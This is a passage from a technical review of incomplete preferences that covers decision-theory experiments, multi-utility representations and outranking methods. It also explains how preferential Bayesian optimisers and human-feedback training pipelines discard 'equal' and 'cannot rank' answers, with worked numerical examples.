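Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, let participants randomise between a bet on a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of colours and a lottery with known odds. About half of the participants chose in a way that conflicts with complete preferences, given an additional assumption about how people value mixtures. The researchers also measured what participants would pay to randomise, because someone who wants to randomise should be willing to pay for it, while someone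 who merely cannot rank the options has no such reason to pay. They conclude that mistakes and distorted views of probability do not explain the pattern.

Halevy and colleagues used bets on shapes that people compared by eye. Each person chose between two bets or mixed them. She also stated what known chance of winning the same prize was worth as much to her as each bet, and could answer with a range. The computer then drew a chance at random. If it was above her range, she received a lottery with that chance of winning. If it was below, she received the bet, and if it was inside, a coin toss decided which she received.

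Suppose she gives a range of 45% to 55% for both shapes. If the computer draws 54%, she gets a coin toss between a 54% lottery and her bet, although an upper limit below 54% would have given her the lottery outright. If her preferences are complete, she must consider this coin toss at least as good as the lottery, whichever shape the bet is on. An equal mix of the coin tosses for the left and right shapes gives her the 54% lottery half the time and an even mix of the two bets the other half. The mixed bet wins 50% of the time, so her overall chance of winning is 52%.

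If two options are each at least as good as the lottery to someone who likes to hedge, a mixture of them should be too. But a 52% chance of the prize is worse than a 54% chance, so someone with complete preferences and a taste for hedging could not have given her answers. Someone with incomplete preferences could, because taking the coin toss would then show only that she did not prefer the lottery.

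Many of the choices fitted the standard model, in which people have exact beliefs. Those that did not were often incompatible even with very general models of complete preferences that allow for hedging. But the incompleteness in this experiment comes from ignorance about the shapes, since everyone wants the prize and measuring the shapes would show which is larger. In Nielsen and Rigotti's gambles, most of the incompleteness came from unsettled tastes.

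### Other reasons for not choosing

The table compares how well the designs exclude other explanations. The entries on regret are inferences from each experiment's rules, not test results.

| Design | Confusion | Cost of thinking | Taste for randomising | Fear of regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small fee for delay (Gerasimou) | Mostly excluded, since everyone had to pass a quiz | Partly excluded, since nobody could leave early | Excluded for delay, but not for ticking everything | Not excluded, since delay postpones the decision |
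| Payment by estimated preferences (Nielsen and Rigotti) | Mostly excluded by checks such as comparing a gamble with itself | Not excluded, since skipping a pair is free | Partly excluded, since "don't know" brings no coin toss | Mostly excluded, since no single answer fixes the payment |
| Paying to randomise (Cettolin and Riedl) | Choice mistakes excluded | Not excluded, since a coin toss saves thought | Excluded if people who want a coin toss would pay for one | Excluded on the same condition |
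| Ranges and mixed bets (Halevy and colleagues) | Excluded by further analyses | Partly excluded, since people took longer when they gave ranges | Largely excluded by the 52% argument | Excluded where it acts like hedging |

Halevy and colleagues raise two problems with paying people according to their estimated preferences. In theory, people might gain by answering untruthfully, and someone who would rather have a coin toss than either gamble cannot convey this to the program. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that people could in principle gain from untruthful answers, but found little sign of them. For example, people repeated 86% of their stated preferences when the forced-choice version paid them directly.

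Estimates of how many people have incomplete preferences vary widely with the method. Nielsen and Rigotti list experiments from the 1980s in which about 10% of people showed indecision, and a 2015 experiment in which 87% said at least once that they were unsure. In the 1980s experiments, the experimenter chose for anyone who said "I do not know", which may have discouraged that answer. People in the 2015 experiment who said they were unsure still had to indicate a choice.

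*Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2025) shows that economists can sometimes use only the totals of many people's choices to reject the assumption that everyone has complete preferences, and applies its methods to the 2018 elections in Ohio. The approach requires a suitable outside variable that shifts choices, and it does not identify which individuals have incomplete preferences, so it is of little use to a program that serves one person.

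### From gambles to designs

Nielsen and Rigotti's payment scheme carries over most easily to human-in-the-loop optimisation. An optimiser also acts on estimated preferences, so the quality of the final design can replace money as the person's reason to answer carefully and to say when she cannot rank a pair. However, her answers also determine which options she sees next, so she may misreport her preferences to steer the search.

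Delay is harder to interpret in a search. Gerasimou's participants knew that if they put off a choice, they might face the same menu again. A person who declines to choose between two designs usually sees new ones, so she may decline in the hope of something better, even when she can easily rank the pair.

Eliaz and Ok's test needs the same options to reappear on different menus. Gerasimou used 50 menus to study six options. A search of twenty rounds that keeps introducing new designs can repeat at most a few of them often enough for the test, but it has the advantage of choosing its own menus. Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, show that testing whether choices fit an incomplete preference becomes computationally hard when researchers cannot choose the menus.

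The rate of 2–3% probably does not carry over to designs, because it comes from gambles with two payments each, while designs can differ in many ways that have no common unit. If people also find it harder to rank designs that are far apart, most unranked pairs should appear in the early rounds, when the optimiser spreads its proposals widely, and ties should become more common later, when the candidates resemble each other. None of these experiments tests that prediction.

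Experiments on visual judgement are closer to design work in one respect. In *The random thickness of indifference*, Duffy and Smith (2024) paid people to judge which of two lines was longer, to study ties that survive a small change in length, which the usual random utility models do not allow. The researchers can check each answer by measuring the lines, but no measurement can check someone's judgement of how a poster looks, so her answers are the only evidence of what she prefers.

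## Representing an incomplete ranking with numbers

An optimiser stores what it learns about a person as numbers so that it can use the estimated utilities of a few dozen settings to predict the utility of settings that nobody has tried. If the person leaves some pairs of settings unranked, the optimiser can represent that with a set of utility functions, but not with a single one.

### Why one function is not enough

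Suppose a utility function u represented the preferences of the reader of the three summaries, with equal numbers whenever she prefers neither option.

1. She prefers neither A nor B, so u(A) = u(B).
2. She prefers A+ to A, so u(A+) > u(A).
3. It follows that u(A+) > u(B), so she should prefer A+ to B. She does not.

The proof uses only the fact that numbers come in order, so no rescaling or cleverer formula avoids it.

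One response is to weaken the condition on the function. As Cailloux and Destercke explain, Robert Aumann's 1962 theory requires only that u(X) > u(Y) whenever the person prefers X to Y. A higher number doesn't have to mean that she prefers the option. The average of the two marks meets this condition, because it puts A+ above A. The option with the highest number is then undominated, because anything she preferred to it would have a higher number.

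But the numbers no longer show which pairs are unranked, and the choice of function determines which undominated option scores highest. The average ranks A+ above B. A function that weights brevity at 0.4 and faithfulness at 0.6 also meets Aumann's condition, but it scores B at 5.4 and A+ at 5.0.

*Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (2025) uses a one-way number of this kind, called a rank. Undominated options have rank 0. Once those are removed, the options that are undominated among the rest have rank 1, and so on. A+ and B have rank 0 and A has rank 1, although the reader does not prefer B to A. Ranks are quick to compute and are enough to find undominated strategies, which is what the paper uses them for.

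A program could also search without representing preferences as numbers. *Interactive Identification and Optimization Using a Binary Preference Relation* describes a search that works directly from a decision-maker's comparisons, and proves that it converges to a best option if finding out her preferences takes no effort. That assumption does not hold for a search limited to twenty rounds, which has to predict most comparisons instead of asking her about them.

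### Several utility functions

With a set of utility functions u₁, …, uₘ, the rule is:

X is at least as good as Y if and only if uᵢ(X) ≥ uᵢ(Y) for every i from 1 to m.

All four relations follow from this rule. X is better than Y, and Y is worse than X, if no function gives X a lower number than Y and at least one gives X a higher number. The two are equal if every function gives them the same number. They are unranked if one function puts X higher and another puts Y higher.

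The table shows two sets of functions that both represent the reader's preferences among A, B and A+. One set consists of the brevity mark and the faithfulness mark. The other consists of two weighted averages of these marks, with weight w on brevity and 1 − w on faithfulness. C is a new summary.

| Summary | Brevity | Faithfulness | Average with w = 0.4 | Average with w = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
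| A | 7 | 3 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| A+ | 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

In both sets, A+ is better than A, and B is unranked against either. If the functions are the marks themselves, C is unranked against every other summary, which describes someone who will not give up any brevity for any amount of faithfulness. If they are the weighted averages, C is better than all three others. Adding the averages for weights between 0.4 and 0.6 would not change the ranking, because each summary's average is linear in w, so a summary that scores at least as high as another at both ends also does so everywhere in between.

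Economists call this a multi-utility representation. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, proved that continuous functions of this kind exist for preferences that are "not too incomplete". Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, found that the conditions for such a representation are surprisingly weak unless the set of functions has to be finite. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets the set as a family of complete preferences that must be unanimous, and notes that a decision-maker is sometimes actually several agents. The two friends who share a pizza are an example, since each has their own utility function.

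### Which axioms survive

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classical theory of choice under risk concerns lotteries, in which each outcome has a known probability. Its axioms are completeness, transitivity, continuity (preferences do not jump when probabilities change very slightly) and independence. Independence means if X is at least as good as Y, a mixture of X with some third option is at least as good as the same mixture with Y in place of X. For example, since the reader prefers A+ to A, she should prefer a coin toss between A+ and B to a coin toss between A and B, even though she cannot rank B against either A+ or A.

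Completeness has always been the axiom with the weakest support. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves calling it "very dubious" and Aumann calling it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", that is, as a standard for how people ought to choose.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok showed in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom* that the other axioms are enough for a multi-utility representation when the outcomes form a compact metric space, as any finite list does. This representation is a set of utility functions for which one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its average utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

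A preference represented by such a set satisfies independence. Under each function, the utility of a coin toss is the average of the utilities of its two outcomes, so replacing an outcome with something no worse cannot lower the average. Transitivity holds because it holds for each function separately. Only completeness can fail, when the functions rank a pair in opposite ways. Dubra and colleagues proved the harder converse, that every preference satisfying the remaining axioms comes from such a set. They also showed that the set is unique in a well-defined sense, though not literally, since doubling a function or adding the average of two functions to the set changes no comparison.

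A single set of functions can represent only transitive preferences, so it cannot represent the intransitive answers that Messerli and Reuter found. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* also covers preferences that need not be transitive or continuous, following a theory by Hara, Ok and Riella that uses several sets of functions. In this theory, one option is at least as good as another if every function in at least one of the sets gives it at least as high a value. The theory covers more people, but an optimiser that uses it has much more to estimate.

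### When beliefs are imprecise

Suppose the reader has exact tastes but is choosing a summary for a colleague, and does not know whether the colleague already follows the story. If the colleague does, brevity matters most, so A is worth 7, A+ is worth 8 and B is worth 3. If not, A and A+ are each worth 3 and B is worth 7. Let π be the probability that the colleague follows the story. Each summary's expected value is then the earlier weighted average, with π in place of w.

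If she can say only that π is between 0.4 and 0.6, she cannot rank B against A or A+. The economist Truman Bewley described this kind of preference in 1986. In his model, a person has a single utility function and a set of probabilities, and she prefers one option to another only if its expected utility is higher under every probability in the set. Bewley also assumed inertia, meaning that she keeps to her current plan unless an alternative is better under all the probabilities.

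If tastes are imprecise too, as Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment allowed, there are more averages to compare. *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019) considers a set of r utility functions and a set of s probabilities, which give r × s averages for each option.

The arithmetic is the same for π and w. Asking the colleague could settle π, but nobody else can tell the reader how much she values brevity.

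A representation can also use exact probabilities while leaving preferences between outcomes almost entirely unspecified. Cailloux and Destercke give an example with three lotteries over three outcomes. The lotteries could represent three settings of a summariser whose output is partly random.

| Setting | Good summary | Fair summary | Poor summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 50% | 30% | 20% |
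| Y | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Z | 70% | 0% | 30% |

Suppose the program's only information about preferences is that good is better than fair and fair is better than poor. Setting Y is then better than X because it is more likely to give a good summary (60% against 50%) and more likely to give one that is at least fair (90% against 80%). Z gives both good and poor summaries more often than X or Y, so it is unranked against both. This criterion, stochastic dominance, gives the same result as checking every utility function that puts the outcomes in the right order. There are infinitely many such functions, but applying the criterion takes only two sums per setting.

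When there are more than two options, a set of functions or probabilities does not determine which to keep. Cailloux and Destercke describe one rule that keeps every undominated option and another, due to Isaac Levi, that keeps an option only if it is best under at least one probability. Suppose a summary D is worth 5.1 whether or not the colleague follows the story. A+ is worth less than D when π is 0.4, and B is worth less than D when π is 0.6, so neither dominates D and the first rule keeps it. But at every value of π, either A+ or B is worth at least 5.2, so Levi's rule excludes D. A coin toss between A+ and B would be better than D, since it is worth between 5.2 and 5.3.

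### How many functions are needed

For a finite list of options, the smallest number of functions needed is the order dimension, which Dushnik and Miller defined in 1941. It is the smallest number of complete rankings that all agree on exactly the comparisons in the partial order. Two rankings are enough for the three summaries. From best to worst, one is A+, A, B and the other is B, A+, A, so they agree only that A+ is above A.

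*The Complexity of the Partial Order Dimension Problem* (Felsner, Mustață and Pergel, 2015) gives a short proof that counting rankings and counting functions give the same number. They turn a ranking into a function by assigning each option its position, counted from the bottom. They turn a function into a ranking by sorting the options by their numbers and breaking any ties in a way that respects the partial order. The proof assumes that no two options are equal, but a program can treat equal options as one.

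Two functions are not always enough. *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings* (Candeal, 2024) gives an example with six options. They could be three drafts, d₁, d₂ and d₃, and their revisions, r₁, r₂ and r₃. Each revision is unranked against its own draft, perhaps because it fixed some faults and introduced others, but is better than the other two drafts. The drafts are unranked among themselves, and so are the revisions.

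| Option | First function | Second function | Third function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| d₁ | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| d₂ | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| d₃ | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| r₁ | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| r₂ | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| r₃ | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Since d₁ and r₁ are unranked, at least one ranking must put d₁ above r₁. The same goes for the other two drafts and their revisions. But no ranking can do this for more than one draft. If a ranking put d₁ above r₁ and d₂ above r₂, it would have to put d₁ above itself, because r₁ is better than d₂ and r₂ is better than d₁. Each draft therefore needs its own ranking, so the example needs three functions. An example with n drafts and n revisions related in this way would need n functions.

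Candeal notes that a finite set of functions can represent any finite partial order, and extends a similar pattern indefinitely to construct an infinite partial order that no finite set can represent. Four continuous settings allow infinitely many designs, so an optimiser that uses two or three functions assumes that these are enough to represent the person's preferences. Complete preferences over an infinite set can also be impossible to represent with a single utility function. This would happen if brevity and faithfulness could take any value, and someone always chose the briefer summary and used faithfulness only to break ties. If both were scored in whole marks from 0 to 10, multiplying brevity by 11 and adding faithfulness would give the right order.

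Finding the smallest number of functions is hard in general. According to Felsner and colleagues, fast algorithms can tell whether two functions are enough, but Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1982 that the same question is NP-complete for three or any larger fixed number. This means nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case, and finding one would give fast algorithms for a huge class of other hard problems. Felsner and colleagues proved that the question for three stays NP-complete even when no three options form a chain from worst to best, as in the example of drafts and revisions.

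*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) shows that constructing a smallest set of functions is therefore also NP-hard. It offers a faster method that may use more functions than necessary, but no more than the size of the largest group of options in which every pair is unranked. For the six drafts and revisions this limit is three, which is also the smallest number that works. The limit can be much higher than necessary. For twenty options with no rankings it is 20, but two functions are enough, one for any order of the options and one for its reverse.

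For an optimiser, this hardness is probably a smaller obstacle than the statistical problem of estimating the functions from noisy answers. A session of twenty rounds involves few options, and the person's answers leave most of the partial order unknown. The optimiser usually has to fix the number of functions in advance.

### Outranking methods

Decision analysts, who help people choose between options using several criteria, have accepted unranked pairs for decades. Slowinski (2023) divides their methods into three families, based on value functions, "if … then" rules and outranking relations. Bernard Roy began the outranking family in the 1960s with a series of methods called ELECTRE. These methods build the relation "at least as good as" pair by pair, without first giving each option an overall score.

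Cailloux and Destercke illustrate the idea with a simplified version of ELECTRE III that uses three criteria. X is at least as good as Y if it scores at least as high on two or more of them, unless Y is ahead by 2 or more on any criterion, which acts as a veto. Suppose X scores (0, 0, 2) and Y scores (1, 1, 0). Y scores higher on two criteria, but X's lead of 2 on the third vetoes the conclusion that Y is at least as good. X scores higher on only one criterion, so it is not at least as good as Y either. The pair is therefore unranked, and more data about X and Y would not change this.

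The majority part of this rule can produce cycles. Among the options (2, 0, 1), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2), each beats the next on two criteria, and the last beats the first on two. The veto at 2 blocks all three comparisons, but a veto at 3 would block none of them and the cycle would remain. An outranking relation may therefore have no multi-utility representation.

PROMETHEE, which Jean-Pierre Brans introduced in 1982, gives each option two numbers. The first measures how strongly the option beats the others on average, and the second measures how strongly the others beat it. PROMETHEE I ranks one option above another only if it does at least as well on both numbers, and leaves the pair unranked if each option does better on one. PROMETHEE II subtracts the second number from the first and ranks all the options by the result.

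PROMETHEE I allows unranked pairs, but its simplest form, which weights the two criteria equally and counts any lead on a criterion in full, would misrepresent the preferences of the reader of the three summaries. A+ beats the other summaries with an average strength of 0.5 and loses to them with an average strength of 0.25. The corresponding figures are 0.5 and 0.5 for B, and 0.25 and 0.5 for A. The method therefore ranks A+ above B and B above A, although the reader cannot rank either pair. Without A+, both figures would be 0.5 for A and for B, and the method would rate them equal.

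Both methods use the analyst's rules and thresholds to decide which pairs are unranked, rather than the person's own statement that she cannot rank them. They show that a recommendation does not need a complete ranking. But if an optimiser can ask her about a pair, her answer is better evidence of whether she can rank it than a veto threshold is.

### Keeping every function that fits

Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński took a different approach, now called robust ordinal regression, in *Ordinal regression revisited* (2008). The person compares a few options she knows well. The method considers only additive utility functions, which convert an option's mark on each criterion into points and add them up, with a higher mark never earning fewer points. Many such functions usually fit her answers, and the method keeps them all instead of choosing one.

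X is *necessarily* preferred to Y if it scores at least as high under every function that fits the answers, and *possibly* preferred if it does so under at least one. To test whether the preference is necessary, a computer finds the fitting function least favourable to X relative to Y and checks whether X still scores at least as high. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) does this for each pair of options using linear programming, a standard and fast technique.

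The additive form lets one answer settle comparisons the person never made. In an example from Cailloux and Destercke, someone prefers (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0). She must then prefer (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0), because both options gain the same points on the first criterion. Her answer does not settle how (1, 1, 1) compares with (0, 2, 2).

Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2021), in *Supporting the robust ordinal regression approach to multiple criteria decision aiding*, applied the method to ten countries that the Economist Intelligence Unit had marked on five aspects of democracy. An imaginary analyst stated three preferences: Malaysia over Mongolia, Singapore over Timor-Leste, and the Philippines over Papua New Guinea. Of the 45 pairs of countries, 16 needed no stated preference because one country's marks were at least as high on every aspect and higher on some. The stated preferences settled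 three more pairs, and transitivity settled another three. For example, Taiwan has higher marks than the Philippines on every aspect, so it must also rank above Papua New Guinea. The other 23 pairs remained unranked.

Infinitely many functions fit the three answers, but Arcidiacono and colleagues found three that together reproduce all 22 settled pairs and all 23 unranked ones. Such a small set also helps explain why a pair is unranked. Malaysia and Singapore are unranked, for example, and one of the three functions puts Malaysia higher solely because it has a better mark for political participation (4.44 against 2.78). An optimiser could likewise show which weighting favours each design in an unranked pair.

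### Whose uncertainty the set represents

Arcidiacono and colleagues call the 23 unranked pairs incomparable, but the analyst never said that they were. He answered only three questions, and might have ranked every country if asked. The set of functions represents missing information about his ranking, whereas in the theory of Ok and colleagues such a set represents the person's preference itself. Cailloux and Destercke call this the difference between "absence of knowledge" and "knowledge of absence".

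More answers can complete a ranking that is incomplete only because too little is known about the person's preferences. Greco and colleagues point out that each informative comparison adds necessary preferences and removes possible ones, so the two relations converge. Slowinski, Greco and Mousseau, in *Multi-criteria ranking of a finite set of alternatives using ordinal regression*, explain that with no answers, one option ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every criterion, and that the ranking is complete when only one function fits the answers. But if the person's own preferences are incomplete, some pairs stay unranked even when those preferences are fully known.

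| | The program is unsure about a complete ranking | The person's preference is incomplete |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meaning of an unranked pair | The answers so far do not settle it | She has no ranking of the pair |
| Useful next step | Ask about this pair, or one that helps to settle it | Accept the answer and ask about something else |
| Effect of more answers | The set shrinks towards one function | The program learns the set more exactly, but it does not shrink to one function |
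| At the end of the search | Return the option that is probably best | Show her the undominated options, or choose one by a stated rule |

The conclusions a program can draw from an answer also depend on what it assumes about the ranking. Suppose it learns that none of three options is better than the first. Cailloux and Destercke note that if the ranking is complete and has no ties, the program can conclude that the person prefers the first option to both of the others. If her preferences may be incomplete, it can conclude only that she prefers neither of the others to the first.

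A program that assumes a single exact weight can misinterpret forced choices. Suppose the reader accepts every weight for brevity between 0.4 and 0.6, so she cannot rank B against A or A+. Forced to choose, she clicks on A rather than B, and later on B rather than A+. Under the assumption of a single exact weight, the first click implies a weight above 0.5, and the second implies a weight below about 0.44. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the program has to treat at least one click as a mistake. Neither click was a mistake, because she chose an undominated option each time.

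Other clicks would leave no visible sign of a problem. If she clicks on A+ rather than B, and later on B rather than A, the program estimates that the weight is between 0.44 and 0.5. No such weight exists, but the program will use this narrow estimate to rank other pairs that she cannot rank.

A program can represent both kinds of uncertainty by treating the ends of her range as the unknowns. If she says she cannot rank A+ against B, the lower end must be below 0.44 and the upper end above it. If she says she prefers A+, the whole range must lie at or above 0.44. Each answer narrows down where the ends can be, and an exact weight is the special case in which they meet. Decision analysts have combined the two ideas in a similar way. Cailloux and Destercke cite a 2011 version of robust ordinal regression that keeps every outranking model that fits the answers, and each of these models can itself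 leave pairs unranked.

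## Why optimisers throw these answers away

An optimiser could use the answers "equal" and "I cannot say" to learn which pairs a person ranks and which she does not. Most optimisers discard both answers before updating their model, including some whose screens offer both. One can check what a given program does by tracing one answer of each kind from the screen to the next question.

### Following two answers through a program

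In one version of Ou and colleagues' study, participants compared two summaries at a time. A participant might judge one pair equal and, for another, tick "I don't know", the study's wording for "I cannot say".

| Stage | What to check | "Equal" | "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screen | Can she give this answer? | Yes | Yes |
| Log | Does the program record it separately? | Yes | Yes |
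| Training data | Does it reach the model? | No | No |
| Model | Do the estimated utilities change? | No | No |
| Next pair | Does it affect what the model proposes? | No | No |

The researchers logged the two answers separately and counted them for their analysis, but removed both before fitting the model. They had built their optimisers with BoTorch, an open-source library for Bayesian optimisation. Its standard model for comparisons stores each answer as an ordered pair of item numbers, with the preferred item first. Numbering starts at zero, so [0, 1] means that the person preferred the first item to the second. The format has no entry for a tie or an unranked pair. Ax, another library that uses this model, converts two-way preferences into the same kind of pair. Anyone who adds an "equal" button to such a program must decide how to record that answer in the list, and the easiest choice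 is to leave it out.

Dropping an answer can also waste the next question. The acquisition function uses the model to choose pairs, so if the model has not changed, the same pair still looks most useful. Unless the program forbids repeats or chooses partly at random, it may show the reader the pair she has just failed to rank, or one very like it.

Ou and colleagues deliberately dropped the "I don't know" answers because EUBO, their optimiser for comparisons, does not model indifference. They considered giving each such pair a random order, but decided against it because the added noise could make the search worse and because it would be a strong assumption about the person's preferences. Dropping the answers was a reasonable choice, since their study compared screens rather than optimisers. However, participants rated how far "I don't know" had helped them give precise feedback to the AI,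 even though the optimiser for comparisons had ignored those answers.

### Nine optimisers, and some others

The same paper, which Ou and colleagues wrote in 2022 and posted in October 2026, lists nine frameworks for Bayesian optimisation in a table. Two take ratings, six ask the person to select a preferred option, and one asks for a ranking. Only the ranking framework, from *Top-k Ranking Bayesian Optimization* (Nguyen, Tay and colleagues, 2020), models indifference. None of them models incomplete preferences.

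The table gives only examples, and it leaves out at least two earlier optimisers that accept ties. *Sequential Preference-Based Optimization* (2018) added a third answer, "equivalent", on the grounds that even experts sometimes struggle to say which of two options they prefer. *Sampling Humans for Optimizing Preferences in Coloring Artwork* (2019) used the same kind of model to choose colours.

The table also omits a method that can represent unranked pairs, although the paper cites it elsewhere. Benavoli, Piga and Azzimonti (2021), in *Choice functions based multi-objective Bayesian optimisation*, let a person pick several options from a set without saying why. Their model gives each option several hidden utilities and assumes that every rejected option is worse than at least one chosen option, and that no chosen option is better than another. They point out that ordinary preferential Bayesian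 optimisation assumes any two options are comparable. If a design has several measurable qualities, this means assuming that the person adds them up with fixed weights. However, their method has no separate answer for a tie, so apart from noise, it treats two chosen options as unranked rather than equal. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (2023) develops the same kind of model.

A later optimiser, *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues, 2025), models indifference between options that differ too little for a person to notice. With these four methods added, the table has thirteen, of which four model ties and one models unranked pairs. None of the thirteen treats "equal" and "I cannot rank these" as different answers.

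The usual definition of the method has not changed either. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review for robotics researchers, still defines preferential Bayesian optimisation narrowly, as learning from noisy two-way answers. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes it the same way, with one hidden utility per option.

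### Where the answers get lost

Many datasets contain no ties or unranked pairs because people had no way to report them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, observe that people who compare a language model's answers usually have to pick one and cannot say that the answers are incomparable. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe the typical dataset as a list of triplets, each with a context, a preferred response and a rejected response. A researcher with such a list cannot tell clear preferences from arbitrary choices.

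Adding a button for indifference or incomparability does not help if the likelihood has only two outcomes. Any other answer has zero probability whatever the utilities are, so Bayes's rule would divide zero by zero. The program must therefore drop the answer or convert it into one of the two answers the likelihood covers. The method of González and colleagues has a likelihood of this kind, and Nguyen and colleagues list its failure to model ties as one of its disadvantages.

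A likelihood with a third outcome can handle ties, but a single hidden score still cannot represent an unranked pair. Under a Gaussian process, two different settings have exactly equal utility with probability zero, so "equal" has to mean "close enough", and someone has to choose or estimate how close.

The acquisition function creates a further difficulty because it usually assumes that there is one best option to find. BoTorch includes a version of EUBO, which values a pair of options by the expected utility of the better one, and its code can also take the previous winner into account when valuing the next option. After "I cannot rank these", there is no winner to use. If the person has several undominated options that she cannot rank, there is also no single best option to find. A tie between two good designs does less harm, since either would do, but for the same reason the program's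 designer may see little point in recording it.

Researchers also tend to treat a failure to choose as noise. Ou and colleagues note that models often treat a reversed choice as a noisy observation, without examining why the person reversed it. According to Drago and colleagues, a common workaround for a missing preference is to attribute it to the expert's irrationality and discard the comparison. They distinguish answers that arise because the question or the data is unclear from those that arise because the expert sees a real conflict between the two options. Practical systems discard both kinds of answer without distinguishing them.

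It is fair to call a slip of the finger noise, and asking again reduces its effect. But when someone has no ranking, each additional forced answer is another arbitrary click, and the program assigns more and more confidence to a meaningless number.

### Ties and "can't tell" in learning from human feedback

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an influential early system that kept ties and dropped pairs that people couldn't rank. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. This system estimated the reward from human comparisons instead of using a written formula. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a program playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot. They could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell".

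If a contractor chose a clip, that clip received a weight of 1 in the database. For a tie, each clip received a weight of one half. The researchers left "can't tell" answers out of the database.

Suppose a program using the plain Bradley–Terry formula considers it equally likely that two clips have the same utility and that the first clip's utility is 3 higher. If the utilities are equal, each clip has a 50% chance of winning. If the first is 3 higher, the chances are 95% and 5%. A tie with half weights counts as the square root of the product of the two chances, which is 0.50 in the first case and 0.21 in the second. A tie therefore raises the probability that the clips are equal from 50% to 70%. The program discards a "can't tell" answer, so the probability stays at 50%. Christiano and colleagues remark that ties give the model significant information as long as they are not too common.

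Dropping the "can't tell" answers made sense in this setting because most of them probably reflected ignorance rather than incomplete preferences. The instructions told contractors to choose "can't tell" if they did not understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate, and told those judging Atari games to avoid it unless they were truly confused. For one task, the instructions warned that there would be many such cases because the pendulum would be off the side of the screen.

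The instructions also made incomplete preferences unlikely. For a hopping robot, the first priority was movement to the right, and height mattered only if the two clips were roughly tied on that measure. A contractor who followed this rule could rank almost any pair she could see clearly. Someone choosing between a brief summary and a faithful one has no such rule, so the same treatment would discard answers that reflect an incomplete preference rather than difficulty seeing the difference.

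Some later systems drop ties as well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without first estimating a reward. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes how two developers prepared such pairs. For Llama 3, Meta kept pairs in which one response was "better" or "significantly better" and discarded those with similar responses. For Qwen2, the developers generated several responses, scored them with a reward model, and kept only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

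These rules give DPO the clear preferences it needs, but they discard judgements that cost money to collect. The paper on ties calls this wasteful and quotes the statisticians Rao and Kupper, who warned in 1967 that a model with no place for ties ignores some of the information people give when they state no preference. Llama 3 and Qwen2 date from 2024, but the triplets that Pukdee and colleagues described as typical in 2026 also leave out ties.

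### One hundred answers about one pair

Suppose a program collects 100 answers about one pair of summaries. Twelve favour the first, 8 favour the second and 80 are "equal". If the program can use only answers with a winner, it has three obvious ways to deal with the 80 "equal" answers.

| Treatment of the 80 | Count for first and second | Share for the first | Log-odds | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
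| Drop them | 12 and 8 | 60% | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Split them evenly | 52 and 48 | 52% | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Flip a coin for each | 52 and 48 on average | 52% on average | 0.08 on average | 0.20, plus the effect of the coins |

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the first count divided by the second. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, they are the estimated difference in utility. The standard error is the typical size of the error in this estimate, given the number of answers the program counts.

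Dropping the ties makes the first summary's lead look five times as large as splitting them does. The 60% figure is correct only as the first summary's share among people who named a winner. Pukdee and colleagues define the preference information in a dataset as this kind of share, and show that fitting a Bradley–Terry model recovers it whenever the model can represent the data. It would be a mistake to read 0.41 as the strength of the typical preference, because most people had no preference. The large standard error gives some protection against this mistake, since it shows that the true value could easily be zero.

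Splitting the ties better represents a group in which most people find the summaries equal. The smaller standard error also implies more certainty that the two are close, which is reasonable if the 80 answers really mean "equal". Some programs record a tie as a full win for each side, giving counts of 92 and 88. This lowers the log-odds to 0.04 and shrinks the standard error further.

Coin flips have no advantage over an even split. With coin flips, the first summary will typically get about 4.5 more or fewer than 40 of the 80 ties. In about 29% of cases, the second summary will end up ahead even though more people preferred the first. Ou and colleagues wanted to avoid this noise.

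Suppose the same 80 people had said "I cannot rank these" instead. Dropping their answers still gives 60%, and splitting them still gives 52%, as do coin flips on average, so the model doesn't record which answer they gave.

The difference would matter if the program slightly improved the first summary. If the 80 people had found the summaries equal, most of them should now prefer the first, which could get as many as 92 votes. If they had been unable to rank the pair, most still couldn't rank it, and the first would still get about 12 votes. A program that had split these 80 people's answers evenly between the summaries and valued the improvement at 1 unit of utility would predict a 75% share for the first summary in both cases.

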